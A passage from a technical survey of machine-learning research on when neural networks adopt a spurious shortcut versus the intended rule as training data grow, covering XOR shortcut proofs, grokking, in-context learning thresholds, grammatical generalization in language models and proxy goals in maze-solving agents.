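In phase retrieval, the network has only one rule to learn. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) adds a rival rule. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a task known as XOR. The third number is the shortcut, and it equals the label except in a fraction *p* of examples. The other numbers are random.

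Here "the first two differ" is the intended rule, "copy the third number" is the spurious rule, and *p* is the disambiguating fraction. The labels contain no errors. The spurious rule is simpler for a network because it is linear, whereas neither of the first two numbers predicts the label on its own.

The network has two layers of ReLU units, which train together. Each step uses a new batch of examples, so the total amount of data is the batch size times the number of steps. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, with probability approaching 1 as *d* grows, the trained network is right on almost all examples where the shortcut works and wrong on almost all of those where it fails. This happens with roughly *d* examples, up to powers of log *d*. An earlier proof had shown that this many examples are enough to learn XOR when there is no shortcut.

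The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The starting weights and the learning rate are small.
- The hidden layer is wider than a power of log *d*.
- Each batch contains many more than *d* examples.
- The disambiguating fraction *p* is much smaller than 1/log *d*.

The last condition restricts the result most. It means *p* goes to zero as the inputs get longer, so the theorem covers only very strong spurious correlations.

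The proof divides training into stages. In a very short first stage, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut takes the sign that makes it useful. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights do too at first, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about √*d*. By the time they have grown noticeably, the network already predicts most labels confidently from the shortcut. Confident correct predictions contribute little to the gradient, so the XOR weights grow slowly for most of the training the proof covers.

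LaBonte and Muthukumar illustrate the stages with one run at *d* = 100 and *p* = 0.1. It uses 10 hidden units, a learning rate of 0.05, starting weight vectors of length 0.01, and batches of 5,000. The shortcut weights quickly outgrow all the others and then keep growing slowly, while the XOR weights stay small.

A lack of evidence can't explain this. Each batch contains about 500 examples on which the shortcut fails. With 100 input numbers, there are 9,900 possible rules of the form "these two differ" or "these two match", and each example rules out about half of the wrong ones. A learner that checked all of these rules, along with "copy the third number", would almost always have the right one after 50 examples.

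### What happens to the shortcut later

The theorem covers only a set number of training steps, so it doesn't show whether a network trained for longer would keep using the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar give a partial answer for constant *p*. In that case, the shortcut weights stop growing once the updates from examples where the shortcut works cancel those from examples where it fails. After that, the XOR weights can keep growing at a steady exponential rate.

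In an idealized version with a single hidden unit, they calculate how long XOR needs to overtake the shortcut. If the XOR weight starts at 0.001, about what we would expect from the starting weights in the run above, and the learning rate and batch size are also the same, the formula gives these values, counted from when the shortcut has settled:

| *p* | Steps until XOR overtakes | Examples in all | Disambiguating examples |
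|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 370 | 1.8 million | 180,000 |
| 1% | 1,700 | 8.4 million | 84,000 |
| 0.1% | 11,400 | 57 million | 57,000 |

As with the ideal learner, the number of disambiguating examples matters more than the total. The number of disambiguating examples varies only threefold while *p* varies a hundredfold, but it is in the tens of thousands, even though a few would be enough to tell the rules apart. Smaller batches would reduce these counts, as long as they still gave an accurate gradient.

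The formula is better at showing how the delay depends on *p* than at predicting when a real network would switch. In the simulations, XOR overtook the shortcut only when *p* was large enough, and several hidden units began computing XOR around step 500. Even then, the network kept the shortcut in other units, which still followed the third number, although the combined output could be right on both kinds of example. A full proof for constant *p* remains open.

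The network in this idealized case learns slowly but isn't trapped, because the shortcut has no barrier around it and the loss keeps falling as XOR grows. A developer who sees only that a model relies on a shortcut can't tell whether it is learning slowly or trapped, but the remedies differ. Longer training on the same data can help a slow learner, while a model trapped in a metastable solution needs more data, more noise or a new start. Every batch in this experiment is new, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more steps.

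### Whether free energy predicts gradient descent

These results bear on a dispute about the Bayesian theory. Watanabe's formula predicts when the posterior moves from one region to another, but it is useful for real networks only if gradient descent moves in a similar way.

There are reasons to expect that gradient descent switches too. Levine cites Khan and Rue, who derive gradient descent and many other training methods as approximations to a single Bayesian update rule. Experiments by Chen and colleagues on an 18-parameter network give more direct support. During training, the loss stayed on plateaus and then fell suddenly, and the plateaus corresponded to the same polygons that dominate the posterior. The estimated learning coefficient rose as the loss fell. Training and the posterior both moved from simple solutions with a high loss to complex ones with a low loss.

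Chen and colleagues conjectured from these parallels that a jump in the posterior, at some number of examples, underlies each drop in the loss. They judged this likely for all the moves they saw except two, for which the analysis was inconclusive.

But the conjecture doesn't require the two moves to happen with the same amount of data, and in this network they don't. All the training runs used 1,000 examples. At that size, the formula with the values given earlier makes the 6-gon about 1,700 times as probable as the 5-gon, but Chen and colleagues never saw training move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon. They did see it move from the 5-gon to the variant that outputs the sixth input's average, even though the plain 5-gon is still about 30 times as probable as that variant under the posterior.

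Gradient descent was therefore behind the posterior in one case and ahead of it in the other, probably because it responds to the slope of the loss rather than to how many settings fit about as well. Getting from the 5-gon to the variant takes little more than raising one offset, which lowers the loss immediately. Getting to the 6-gon means moving all the arrows to make room for a sixth. Chen and colleagues suggest that when two regions are far apart or separated by a high barrier, the posterior can move between them even though training doesn't. They add that training might still make the move, with a low probability at each step.

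The starting points limit what these runs can show. Some began close to a 4-gon, and 400 others began from samples of the posterior at 100 examples. A random start might reach the 6-gon by a different route. Even so, the runs show that the dataset size at which the posterior switches is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the size at which a trained network will.

### The opposing staircases problem

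Levine proposes testing the connection first in deep linear networks, where both sides are easier to calculate. These networks learn the patterns in their data one after another, from strongest to weakest. If a pattern has strength *s* and the network has so far learned an amount *a* of it, then under suitable starting conditions

τ d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*),

where τ sets the time scale. When *a* is close to zero it barely changes, then it rises quickly and levels off at *s*. The loss therefore falls like a staircase, with a drop each time the network learns a pattern. Levine asks whether a measure of complexity climbs an opposing staircase at the same time.

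The first difficulty is defining that measure. The learning coefficient makes sense at a minimum, but each plateau is near a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The definition requires the volume of good enough settings to shrink to zero as the tolerance does. Near a saddle it never does, because settings in the falling directions have lower loss than the saddle and so count as good enough at any tolerance. One option is to count only settings whose loss is within the tolerance of the saddle's loss, above or below. The problem is to find the right definition, calculate the measure at each saddle, and prove or disprove that it rises at every step.

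A proof would be the first exact link between the geometry that governs the posterior and the order in which gradient descent learns. But it wouldn't settle what happens when gradient descent gets stuck in an inferior minimum. Chen and colleagues note that, under some conditions, every local minimum of a deep linear network is also a global one, so these networks have no inferior minima. The posterior and gradient descent differ most where such minima exist.

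## At what dataset size does a network stop memorising and learn the rule?

A network can fit its training examples by storing each answer separately or by learning a rule that produces all of them. More data of the same kind can shift ordinary training from storing answers to learning the rule. The clearest evidence comes from addition on a clock face with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 makes 37. Experimenters train a small transformer on a random share of the 12,769 possible addition problems and test it on the rest.

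These networks often show *grokking*, which means they soon get every training sum right but get the other sums right only after much more training on the same data. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a run in which the network had memorised its training sums by step 200. Its error on the test sums began to fall around step 3,500, and it generalised well by step 6,000.

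### Why storing answers becomes expensive

Once a network gets every training sum right, it can still lower its loss by giving the correct answers higher probabilities. This requires raising each correct answer's *logit*, the score that the network converts into a probability, and higher logits generally require larger weights. Experimenters usually add *weight decay*, a penalty on the parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), which favours smaller weights.

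Varma and colleagues call one mechanism more *efficient* than another if it produces equally large logits with a smaller parameter norm. If two mechanisms in a network both produce the correct output for every training example, gradient descent can lower the penalized loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

A memorising mechanism has to store every new example, so it needs a larger norm to produce the same logits as the dataset grows. The general solution doesn't, because the same calculation works for every sum. It represents each number as an angle, adds the angles for *a* and *b*, and scores each candidate answer *c* with terms of the form cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), for a few whole numbers *k*. Every term is largest at the correct answer. Memorising therefore needs a smaller norm when there are few training sums, but the general solution needs a smaller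 one once the dataset passes the *critical dataset size*, the point where the two are equally efficient.

Weight decay therefore favours the solution with the smallest weights among those that fit the training data equally well, and which solution that is changes with dataset size. This penalty depends on how large the weights are, whereas the complexity term in the free energy depends on how few weight settings fit the data.

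To measure the norms needed for memorising and for following the rule separately, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise. They trained others on large datasets and kept those in which the cosine pattern accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. To produce a given logit, the memorising networks needed a larger norm when they had more data, but the rule-following networks did not. Efficiency also depended heavily on the random starting weights, so the critical size varies from run to run.

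### Taking data away

If memorising is more efficient on small datasets, a network that has learned the rule should lose it when the dataset shrinks. Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks on all 12,769 sums, then training them further on a small random subset. They ran ten networks on each of seven subset sizes, from 390 to 1,494 sums. All the networks kept perfect accuracy on the sums still in training. On the smallest subsets, accuracy on the other sums fell to almost zero. They call this drop *ungrokking*.

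The drop came at the same subset size for every strength of weight decay tested. The theory predicts this because the strength of weight decay doesn't change which mechanism is more efficient. Several other arithmetic and algebraic tasks gave similar results.

The experiment comes close to isolating the effect of data quantity. The network stays the same, and the subset is a random sample of the original data, so it contains no new examples that could overwrite what the network had learned. Reducing the number of examples is enough to make the network stop using the rule.

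Under the theory, a network trained near the critical size can, but need not, end up with a mixture of both mechanisms. Varma and colleagues looked for such mixtures in 200 runs from random weights, ten at each of 20 sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 sums. At least six runs ended with partial generalisation, which they call *semi-grokking*. One example reached 83% accuracy on the test sums. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. One network trained on 1,532 sums stayed near 55% for ten million epochs and then rose to 100%. Some of the six might have done the same with more time, so they are weaker evidence than the reversion to memorising.

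The critical size also depended on the network's starting weights. One network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 sums to reach 70% test accuracy, while networks that had already learned the rule kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification.

A network trapped in a worse solution would show such a lag. On small datasets, networks that started from the rule also reached a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights, so the randomly started networks had not found the best available solution. They may have been trapped or just slow.

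Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because grokking also occurs without it, though more slowly and less reliably. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself tends to produce small weights, which adds to the effect of weight decay. They also point out that the change is sharp because clock arithmetic, unusually, has no solutions between the memorised table and the exact rule. A language model, by contrast, learns many partial skills, which require weights of different sizes and develop at different speeds.

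### Too little data or too little time

Stopping a run early can make slow learning look like a lack of data. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, fitted a formula to the number of steps that networks take to generalize on clock addition and division. Doubling the share of the data used for training cuts that number to about a quarter, while doubling the network's width cuts it by only about 17%. Such a formula gives a finite number of steps for every dataset size, so it can't be used to find a critical size. Kataria counted a run as a failure if it had not generalized within 150,000 steps, far fewer than some of Varma and colleagues' networks needed.

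Varma and colleagues compared how efficient the two solutions are once learned, but how long each takes to learn also matters. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured both times for modular division, which is division on a clock face, using clock faces of different sizes. They timed memorising by training on random labels. Memorising slowed sharply as the data filled more of the network's capacity. Their fitted formula gives about 37 epochs to memorise data that fills 10% of the capacity and about 3,100 for data that fills half. As a result, small networks generalised without memorising first, even when they had room to store the whole dataset.

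The network size at which the two times are equal was a good guide to where grokking began, although it was typically about 48% too large. Song and Ye's formulas also predicted that, for clocks with more than about 168 hours (about 14,000 training examples), no network of any size would consistently memorise first. This was roughly right, as they still found consistent grokking at 173, 181 and 191 hours, but not at 193, 197 or 199. A larger clock also changes the task, so these experiments don't vary the amount of data alone.

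Once a network has enough data to learn a rule, adding more can slow the learning. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained small transformers to fill in a table that scores how well two short strings of DNA letters align. The networks reached high accuracy on new strings in the fewest updates at an intermediate dataset size. With more data, they still learned the task but needed more updates.

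So and colleagues also attached four random bits to each answer, and the network could learn these bits only by memorising them. Memorising them took longer as the dataset grew, which supports the idea that a table becomes harder to store with more data. On large datasets, the network learned to fill in the alignment table before it had memorised the four bits.

The slowdown depends on the task, and nothing comparable occurred in three-digit multiplication. So and colleagues think small samples sometimes contain accidental patterns that help a network start learning the rule, and these patterns fade in larger samples. In a simpler task, deliberately adding such patterns to the training data made networks generalize sooner on unbiased test data.

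### Do larger networks need more data or less?

Two studies from 2024 found opposite effects of network size on how much data a network needs. Huang, Hu and colleagues found in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* that larger networks needed less data to learn clock addition. Zhu, Fu and colleagues found in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* that larger networks needed more data to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative.

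| | Huang and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Addition with 113 hours | Sentiment of film reviews |
| Training examples | 2,000 to 4,000 | About 2,100 to 21,000 |
| Network widths | 32 to 64 | 16 to 256 |
| Accuracy that counts as success | Nearly 100% | About 80% |
| Effect of a larger network | Width 64 needs about 3,000 examples, width 32 about 4,000 | The share of the data needed to reach 80% rises with width |

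The tasks differ in whether a rule can fit all the data. In clock addition, the exact rule gets every training sum right, so it can replace the memorised table completely. In Zhu and colleagues' main example, the network reached only about 87% accuracy on new reviews while fitting nearly all the training reviews. It must therefore have memorised some reviews that its general rule got wrong, and a larger network can do this more easily.

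Zhu and colleagues also multiplied the starting weights by ten and used weak weight decay to make grokking easier to produce on text. Large starting weights favour memorising, and weak weight decay is slow to shrink them. They defined the critical size by a level of test accuracy rather than by equal efficiency, so a larger network that generalises slightly less well appears to have a larger critical size, even if its mechanism hasn't changed. Accuracy on the reviews rose gradually with more data, from about 67% to 80%, without the abrupt change seen in arithmetic.

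Neither study changed these features one at a time, so we can't tell which of them reverses the effect. Huang and colleagues' result may also depend on the network having nothing else to learn. When they mixed in a second task that the network could only memorise, networks had to be about 1,570 times larger to learn the addition rule. Language models have to memorise many facts, so their critical sizes could differ greatly from those of networks that learn only arithmetic.

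### Grokking as a choice between basins

Another approach compares the two solutions by their learning coefficients instead of their parameter norms. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) describes grokking as a move between two *basins*, regions of weight settings with almost no training error. The paper gives exact formulas for the learning coefficient λ in networks with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs.

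Under fairly general conditions, and up to a ceiling, each hidden unit adds the same amount to λ (169 on a clock with 113 hours), so a solution that needs fewer distinct hidden units has a smaller λ. Cullen and colleagues argue that the memorising basin has a larger λ than the basin with the rule, so an ideal learner would favour the rule. Alignment researchers worry about the reverse case, in which the intended rule is the more complex one.

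These formulas describe only which basin an ideal learner favors, not when gradient descent moves there. In experiments, the estimated coefficient changed as the network began to generalize, so it may help track the move, but it doesn't predict how long the move takes.

The theory also doesn't give a critical dataset size by itself, because it compares fixed regions of weights, whereas memorising requires different weights for each dataset. A network that has memorised 2,000 sums will get most of the next 2,000 wrong until it has memorised those too.

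### Recalling old tasks or solving new ones

Networks can memorise whole tasks as well as single answers. A transformer can often learn a task from a few examples in its input without any change to its weights, an ability called *in-context learning*. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) asked how many tasks a transformer must train on before it can learn new tasks this way.

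Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. The transformer saw a sequence of up to 16 inputs, each paired with an output, and predicted each output from the pairs before it. Each output was a weighted sum of the numbers in its input, plus noise. One strategy is recall: check which training tasks fit the pairs so far and average those. Another is to estimate the eight weights directly with ridge regression, a standard method. Recall gives the lowest possible error on the training tasks, however many there are, but it works poorly on new tasks, for which ridge regression is the best strategy.

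With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved as if it were recalling them. With more tasks, it gradually moved towards ridge regression, and with tens of thousands it solved new tasks almost as well as ridge regression. The experiment kept the number of training sequences fixed at 128 million, so it changed the composition of the data rather than the amount.

Raventós and colleagues then kept the tasks the same and increased the number of sequences up to 512 million. With 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, the extra data moved the transformer towards recall and away from ridge regression. With 32,768 or more, it moved the transformer closer to ridge regression. They call the point between these two ranges the *task-diversity threshold*. Below it, more data from the same tasks made the model worse at tasks it had not seen.

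Later work questions whether models above the threshold stay there. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on regression and two other kinds of task. They found that, even with many tasks, longer training slowly moved the models towards recall. Every training sequence was new, so longer training also meant more data. They explain the drift with a formula for the odds between the two strategies:

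log odds of recall = γ*N*<sup>1−*a*</sup>Δ*L* − (complexity penalty)

*N* is the number of training steps, Δ*L* is how much better recall fits the training tasks, and γ and *a* are fitted constants. Recall is more complex because it requires storing every task, so the general method dominates at first. As in the free energy, recall's better fit eventually outweighs its complexity penalty. Adding tasks raises the penalty and shrinks Δ*L*, which delays the switch to recall. With three fitted constants per setting, the formula closely matched the transformers' predictions.

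*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. Its transformers predicted sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks learned to recognize the chains and never learned the general method. With more, they learned the general method first but later switched to recall. The general method lasted longer with more chains, and Gibson and colleagues estimate that it would last indefinitely above about 7,000.

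The change at 94 chains comes from differences in how fast the network learns the two competing mechanisms. Of 64 networks trained on 94 chains from different random weights, some learned the general mechanism quickly and others never did. When Gibson and colleagues made the network learn the general mechanism more slowly, without changing the architecture, the threshold roughly doubled. When they gave the network the identity of each chain, which makes recall easier, the threshold rose about tenfold.

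The 7,000 figure probably reflects how many chains the network can store. It is an extrapolation, and a second method gave about 5,000. If regression works the same way, some models that seem to have settled on the general method may not have trained long enough to switch away from it. However, Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller transformer four times longer and found that its threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, did not move.

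That smaller transformer had a lower threshold than the main one, and Wurgaft and colleagues also found more recall in wider networks. Larger models in these experiments therefore need more variety before they generalise, which resembles Zhu and colleagues' result for film reviews. Extra capacity helps recall because recall fits the training tasks better than the general method does, an advantage that memorising doesn't have in clock addition.

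The range of tasks can matter as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) represents tasks as points on a sphere and trains transformers on tasks from a region around one pole. The transformers solved tasks near the opposite pole only when the training region extended to about 120 degrees from the first pole, whatever the dimension of the tasks.

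### A memorised table is not a shortcut

Grokking shows that the amount of training data alone can change what a trained network does, but memorising differs from following a spurious rule. A memorised table needs another entry for every new example. A simple shortcut, such as "go right", needs no more storage for a million examples than for a thousand if it fits them all. Only disambiguating examples add to the storage it needs, because the network has to memorise them as exceptions.

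A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the intended rule costs as much as memorising 2,000 examples, the shortcut costs as much as memorising 500, and costs simply add up. Without a shortcut, the intended rule becomes cheaper than a memorised table at 2,000 examples. With the shortcut, the network needs to store only a fraction *p* of the examples, so the intended rule becomes cheaper when

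500 + *np* > 2,000, or *n* > 1,500/*p*.

At *p* = 1%, that takes 150,000 examples, 75 times as many as without the shortcut. At *p* = 0, it never happens. As with the ideal learner, the outcome depends on the number of disambiguating examples, *np*. Real parameter norms may not add up this simply, and none of the grokking experiments above included a shortcut.

Recall in the regression experiments is closer to a spurious rule in one respect. Only new tasks provide evidence against it. More sequences from the same tasks do not, just as more levels with the coin at the right-hand end provide no evidence against "go right".

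Memorising is also much easier to detect than a shortcut. A network that has only memorised clock sums fails on nearly all new sums, so an ordinary held-out test reveals it. A network that follows a shortcut fails only on the disambiguating examples, so at *p* = 1% it would still score about 99% on a held-out test from the same source.

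## Do trained models move from a shortcut to the intended rule as data grow?

To find out whether more data moves a model off a shortcut, experimenters have to build a shortcut into the training set and test the model on cases where the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. Several groups have done this with language models and agents, and under some conditions the models move towards the intended rule. But most of the experiments changed the mixture of the data, and those that increased the amount usually changed something else too.

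### Grammar against surface cues

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran an early direct test with RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in words missing from a text. They pretrained versions of the model on different amounts of ordinary text. They then fine-tuned each version on about 10,000 labelled examples to sort sentences into two classes, and checked which rule it adopted.

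In one task, every sentence in the first class has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", while sentences in the second class have neither. The model can sort the sentences by the form of the main verb or by whether they contain "the". The grammatical rule is harder to apply because an "-ing" verb elsewhere in the sentence doesn't count. "Cats who eat mice are purring" fits the rule, but "Cats who are eating mice purr" doesn't, because its main verb is "purr". Grammar is the intended rule because preferring grammar over surface cues helps in most language tasks.

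Warstadt and colleagues built 20 such tasks by pairing each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features. The other grammatical features were an irregular past-tense verb, an adjective, and the construction that distinguishes "Sue is eager to sleep" from "Sue is likely to sleep". The other surface features were sentence length, title-style capitalization, "the" as the first word, and "the" coming before "a".

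After fine-tuning, they tested the model on sentences in which the two features disagree, so every answer follows exactly one of the two rules. The score is the correlation between the model's answers and those the grammatical rule would give. It is 1 if the model always follows grammar, −1 if it always follows the surface feature, and 0 if it has no overall preference. When errors are equally common in both classes, the score equals the share of answers that follow grammar minus the share that follow the surface feature, so a model that follows grammar 75% of the time scores 0.5. The test sentences had different structures from the training sentences, so the model couldn't succeed by recognising a familiar pattern.

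Warstadt and colleagues pretrained three models on each of four amounts of text, from 1 million to 1 billion words. They also tested the public version of RoBERTa, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words. They fine-tuned every model with disambiguating fractions *p* of 0%, 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%, or 0, 10, 30 and 100 disambiguating examples in a training set of 10,000.

| Words of pretraining text | Preference at *p* = 0 | Where grammar overtakes the surface rule |
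|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Surface | Still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Surface | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Leans towards grammar, but often surface | Already under way at 0% |

Models with more pretraining therefore needed fewer disambiguating examples. The paper calls each change a phase transition, but results from four values of *p* can only locate a change between two adjacent values.

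The averages hide large differences between tasks. Most models ignored sentence length and followed grammar even when *p* was zero. They strongly preferred capitalisation to grammar, and less strongly preferred the presence of "the" to grammar. The public model, however, usually followed grammar rather than the presence of "the", even though "the" predicted every training label. When the task paired irregular verbs with capitalisation, the public model needed 10 disambiguating examples to adopt the grammatical rule, the models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100, and the models trained on 1 million words never adopted it.

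### Detecting a feature and preferring it

A model might follow the surface rule because it can't detect the grammatical feature. To check, Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned every model on control tasks in which only one feature predicted the label. Most models did almost perfectly, even on new sentence structures, but those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on the adjective task and the "eager" and "likely" task.

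A model pretrained on a million words could identify the form of the main verb when nothing else predicted the label, yet still rely on the word "the" when both predicted it. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models need relatively little text to represent grammatical features and far more to rely on them when a simpler clue also works.

We can read this in terms of the ideal learner's prior gap, *B*. Pretraining text has no labels for the later sorting task, so it can't supply disambiguating examples, but it can change how plausible each rule is to the model before fine-tuning starts. A smaller gap takes fewer disambiguating examples to overcome, which matches the pattern in the table. For the public model, the gap has closed on some tasks, so the model favors the grammatical rule even without fine-tuning examples that contradict the surface rule.

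The models differed in more than the amount of training text. Those trained on a million words had about 45 million parameters, while all the others had about 125 million. The number of training steps and the number of examples per step also varied. Warstadt and colleagues left out results for models that had failed the relevant control task, so the averages for the smallest amounts of text cover fewer tasks.

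The public model differs most from the rest. The other models were trained on Wikipedia and self-published books, in roughly constant proportions. A different group trained the public model, and its data also included news, web pages and stories. There was only one public model, compared with three models for each smaller amount of data.

The cleanest comparison is among models trained on 10 million to 1 billion words, because network size and text sources stayed the same. As the amount of text grew, the number of disambiguating examples needed fell from between 30 and 100 to between 10 and 30. None of these models showed an overall preference for grammar without disambiguating examples. Only the public model did, and it differed from the others in both the amount of text and its sources.

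### Better scores from less text

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of test on models from a 2023 competition. Entrants could train on at most 100 million words, about the most that a child hears by age 13. If a preference for grammar required billions of words, none of these models could acquire it. The scores below are averages over tasks.

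| Model | Training text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M, a standard model the organisers trained | 10 million words | 0.10 |
| OPT-125M | 100 million words | 0.13 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 0.29 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.47 |
| Contextualizer | 100 million words | 0.58 |
| Public RoBERTa | About 30 billion words | 0.24 |
| Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters | About 2 trillion words and word pieces | 0.26 |

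The standard model's scores are close to zero, so on average it had no strong preference. But strong preferences in opposite directions on different tasks could cancel out in the average. The average also understates any preference for surface rules if it includes control tasks, which a model can pass whichever rule it prefers.

The organisers drew the 10-million-word dataset at random from the larger one, so comparing each model's two scores comes close to showing the effect of quantity alone. Ten times as much text raised the standard model's score by only 0.03 and ELC-BERT's by 0.18. The choice of method mattered more, since ELC-BERT scored higher with 10 million words than the standard model did with 100 million, and slightly higher than Llama 2 did with trillions.

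ELC-BERT gives each layer a weighted mixture of the outputs of all earlier layers. It builds on an architecture that combines several other improvements to the transformer. Its developers also trained it for more than 450 passes over the 100-million-word dataset and more than 2,000 over the 10-million-word one. Contextualizer's developers instead made extra training samples by combining chunks of text from different contexts. Repeating this 40 times produced as many samples as a 4-billion-word dataset would, without any new text.

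These results suggest that a model doesn't always need a billion words, or thirty billion, to prefer grammar. They don't show which change to the architecture or training was responsible, because the entries differed in several ways at once. Teams could also choose their own fine-tuning settings, and the organisers removed test sentences containing words that were rare in the small dataset, so the scores are not directly comparable with those from 2020.

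### Sentences that favour a rule without testing it

Pretraining can change a model's preference even without examples of the later task. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) studied a similar effect in small transformers trained from scratch on artificial English with a 72-item vocabulary.

One task was to turn a statement into a question. For "The dog will chase the cat that can swim", moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the correct question, "Will the dog chase the cat that can swim?" For "The dog that can swim will bark", the same rule gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" instead of the correct "Will the dog that can swim bark?", because English moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Qin and colleagues call the spurious rule, moving the first auxiliary, "linear". They call the intended rule, moving the main clause's auxiliary, "hierarchical"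 because it depends on how clauses are nested.

Both rules gave the right answer on every question in the training set, so *p* was zero. The training set could also include a second task, in which the network only had to repeat a statement. Qin and colleagues varied the kind of statement and trained 50 networks on each version, with different random seeds. A seed is a number that determines the random parts of training, such as the starting weights.

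The rule the networks learned depended mainly on whether the statements they had to repeat were centre-embedded. In a centre-embedded sentence, one clause interrupts another, as "that can swim" does in "The dog that can swim will bark". In a right-branching sentence, the extra clause comes at the end. Without centre-embedded statements, none of the 50 networks learned the intended rule, whether they had right-branching statements to repeat or no statements at all. When all the statements were centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured the intended rule. Every network scored 100% on ordinary test questions.

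The networks learned by predicting the next word in both statements and questions. In a right-branching sentence, a verb usually comes soon after its subject, so the last few words are enough to predict it. In a centre-embedded sentence, a clause of any length can separate the verb from its subject, and the network has to keep track of two subjects and two verbs. Qin and colleagues argue that representing the sentence as a tree does this more efficiently, and that it leads the network to prefer the hierarchical rule for questions too.

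The repeated statements determined which rule most networks learned, even though they are not disambiguating examples, because neither rule for forming questions applies to them. Counting only disambiguating examples can therefore leave out data that affects which rule a model learns, particularly when the model uses the same internal components for several tasks.

A second task, changing verbs from past to present tense, gave a more gradual result. In "The keys to the cabinet are here", the verb agrees with "keys", but a network could learn to match it to the nearest noun, "cabinet". The training sentences again fit both rules, because the two nouns were always both singular or both plural. Qin and colleagues varied the share of centre-embedded sentences from 5% to 95% while keeping the total number of sentences fixed. At 5%, most networks did worse than chance on right-branching test sentences,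 which suggests that they matched the verb to the nearest noun. As the share rose towards 50%, most networks came to use the correct subject in both kinds of sentence.

### Why identical data can lead to different rules

Networks that differed only in their random seed sometimes learned opposite rules. To study this, Qin and colleagues combined 50,000 questions with 50,000 statements, using five mixtures of centre-embedded and right-branching statements. Every 2,000 training steps, they recorded each network's accuracy on questions where the rules give different outputs.

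Some networks settled at a stable accuracy, while others swung between high and low accuracy until training ended. Every network that settled finished at either 100% or 0%, so it followed one of the two rules consistently. When nearly all the statements were of one kind, the networks usually learned the rule that kind favours. When 10% of the statements were right-branching and the rest centre-embedded, some networks learned the intended rule and others the spurious one, and more networks failed to settle than with the more uniform mixes.

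Qin and colleagues' explanation is that the two rules compete. Both rules fit every training question, but the two kinds of statement favour different rules. Small differences in the starting weights or the order of the examples can then decide which rule a network learns. The swings during training fit this account, because single networks move back and forth between the two behaviours.

A developer could easily miss the difference, because the training loss and the accuracy on ordinary questions were stable and nearly the same for every seed. Averaging over seeds can also hide it. An average accuracy of 50% on the disambiguating questions could come from networks that each apply the intended rule half the time, or from a set in which half the networks always apply it and the rest never do.

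The variety of the statements mattered, as well as their kind. Qin and colleagues kept the number of centre-embedded statements at 50,000 and varied how many grammatical structures they contained. With fewer than five structures, training was stable, but the networks only memorised, applying the intended rule to structures from the training set and failing on new ones. With between 5 and 20 structures, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the intended rule.

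In another set of runs, high variety led the networks to settle on the spurious rule instead. In these runs, 99% of the statements were right-branching, and the variety came from the 1% that were centre-embedded. As before, low variety led to memorising and intermediate variety to instability. Variety seems to encourage a network to adopt some general rule, and the balance of sentence types seems to determine which one.

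These tests of variety kept the number of statements fixed, so they don't directly measure the effect of quantity. But a larger sample of natural text usually contains more distinct structures. If a model changed its rule after training on more text, the added variety might be the cause, and adding more sentences with the same few structures might have had no effect.

### How rare disambiguating levels can be

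Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how large *p* must be for ordinary training to produce the intended behaviour in agents. They used three grid worlds in which a mouse moves through a maze.

| World | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Disambiguating levels | *p* at which ordinary training succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | The cheese is somewhere else | About 10% |
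| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | The cheese and the dish are apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests, using one key for each | Collect keys as well as opening chests | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

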